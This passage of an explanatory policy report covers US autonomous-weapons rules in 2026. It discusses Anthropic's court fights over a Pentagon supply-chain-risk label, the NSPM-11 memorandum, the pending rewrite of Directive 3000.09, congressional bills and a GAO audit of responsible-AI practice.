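Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the procurement law. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, but the judge noted that the government had kept negotiating a contract with the company after declaring it a risk. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

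The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution. The court found "ample support" for the designation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

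The judges' concerns are relevant to whether a language model is fit to control a weapon, though neither case was about that question. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". For them, this made the Pentagon's distrust of the company more reasonable. But unpredictability was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could correctly reply that it can test a model for errors but not a supplier's intentions, but that doesn't show the model is ready to choose targets.

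The ruling may matter more to other suppliers than to Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting the company, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply chain risk. A firm with doubts about a military use of its product now has a strong financial reason to keep quiet about them. If firms do keep quiet, the Pentagon will hear fewer warnings from the people who know the models best and will have to rely more on its own testing.

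### The June memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a new review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

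The memorandum does contain safeguards. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) lists requirements that AI be reliable and controllable, and that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The last requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it settles who may give a weapon orders but not how specific those orders must be. The launcher-hunting drone would meet it as long as an authorized commander had sent it out, even though no person had seen the launcher it hit.

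It also fits the dispute with Anthropic, since a supplier is outside the chain of command. Under NSPM-11, contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading essential systems without federal approval. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the new policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists material changes to an AI system among the memorandum's restrictions. These terms move decisions about limits from the companies to the government, which makes the government's own directive more important.

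Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent weapons and targeting software from killing American troops by mistake. He warned that such incidents could lead other countries to close their bases or airspace to American forces, and that an enemy might trick hastily fielded systems into causing one. He asked for answers by June 26. His argument doesn't depend on a moral objection to autonomous weapons, because someone who cares only about winning would also want to know whether a fast rewrite had considered these risks.

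### What a new text could change

The 90-day deadline passed on September 3. By December 2, 2026, no revised directive had appeared in public, so the 2023 version was still the latest available. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April, but there is no public evidence that it has.

Several clauses will be worth comparing when a new text appears, because small changes to them would have large effects.

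| Clause | What the 2023 text does | A change that would reduce human control | A change that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Requires "appropriate levels" | Requiring only respect for the chain of command | Defining a minimum, such as a person choosing each target or group |
| Target groups | Excludes types of target, such as a model of tank | Letting an operator select a type | Limiting the time between selection and attack |
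| Exemptions | Cover supervised defense against equipment | Adding attacks, or people as targets | Requiring a fast or large attack when the vehicle defended is uncrewed |
| Senior review | Three officials, twice | One official, or one review | Publishing how many weapons pass and fail |
| Scope | Excludes software that is not part of a weapon system | Excluding more kinds of system | Covering software that recommends targets |

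The definition of a target group is probably the most important of these. If selecting "any destroyer of this model" counted as selecting a target, a missile with Work's list of ship types and the drones with the order to sink "any landing craft" would be classified as semi-autonomous and would not need senior review. Officials could then accurately say that an operator selects every target. Tan argued in Just Security in July that the Pentagon should update its definitions without overhauling them, which would at least make such a shift easier to see.

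The planned Autonomous Warfare Command creates another gap in the directive. The directive requires the heads of the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit their weapons for review. Other commands mostly use weapons that someone else bought. Vincent reported that Hegseth wants the new command to have powers like those of a service. If it gets them, the directive will need to require it to submit weapons too.

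### Promises, bills and an audit

In 2026, officials promised varying degrees of human control, from the Air Force's rule that only an operator may release a weapon to Drone Dominance's use of operators "on the loop". The directive requires neither arrangement, so later officials could change either one without amending it. Hegseth assured senators that AI is not making lethal decisions, but his assurance does not limit what the Pentagon may field next year.

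Congress could make some limits permanent. A Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Another Senate bill, S. 4697, refers to the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so if the bill became law, the Pentagon could not loosen the standard by rewriting its own plan. The House has its own proposal, the July bill on verifying AI-generated targets. Committee approval does not make a rule binding, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

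GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how the Pentagon follows its existing rules. Its audit, published on October 14, surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems operationally. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

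Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the principles came from a memo and were not binding rules. But the directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the plan that carries out that memo. It also requires somebody to monitor an autonomous weapon after senior officials approve it for fielding. Uncertainty about monitoring would be a more serious failing in such a weapon than in a surveillance tool.

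The staffing figures are more worrying because they don't depend on a small sample. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had permission to hire 10 people in 2023. In February 2026 it had filled three of those posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify who oversees AI, but had carried out neither by October 22. Having fewer people to advise on AI will make it harder to review weapons either quickly or well. Officials who want faster approvals could speed them up somewhat by hiring reviewers, without weakening the review.

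### Is flexible wording a strength?

Supporters of the directive's wording think no single form of human control suits every weapon. A person can reasonably approve each strike on a building but can't approve each shot at 30 incoming drones. A rule that named one form of control would either forbid some defenses that save lives or be so loose that it hardly limited attacks. The hypothetical gun and launcher-hunting drone show that the current rule can treat different weapons differently.

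But the same flexibility lets control weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose officials approve a drone that may search for targets for 10 minutes, then one that may search for 40, then one that may search all night. Each step looks small beside the one before, and all three drones can satisfy "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Its criticism is stronger because the reviews are secret, so the public can't see what officials have accepted as appropriate or notice if the standard slips.

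Human control can also weaken in systems the directive doesn't cover, such as the software that recommended targets in Iran. A stricter rule about what missiles may do on their own would not have prevented the strike at Minab.

Critics on the other side think the directive discourages useful weapons. A program manager who believes that autonomous weapons are forbidden won't propose one, and one who wants to avoid the review may design a weaker system. The launcher-hunting drone, for example, could avoid review if it needed an operator to mark each target, but it would then be useless against an enemy who jammed its link. NSPM-11 reflects this concern in its aim of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that Gallego questioned in his letter.

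The evidence for this view is weaker than the evidence that people misunderstood the directive. The Pentagon has not published how many weapons it has reviewed, how long the reviews took or how many it rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether the process has delayed anything useful. If managers wrongly think the directive bans autonomous weapons, the Pentagon should explain it better and help them through the review. Removing the review would make sense only if it did more harm than it prevented. Publishing these figures each year would help settle whether it does, and would answer some of Human Rights Watch's concerns without revealing how any weapon works.

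By December 2026, the directive let machines choose targets in supervised defense without senior review, and in attacks with approval from the required officials. People still had to authorize the use of every weapon, but they did not have to choose each target. The need for speed explains the exemption for defending crews and bases, but not the 2023 exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which applies even when there is time to decide. The rewrite ordered in 2026 was meant to help adopt AI faster and stop suppliers from setting limits on its use.
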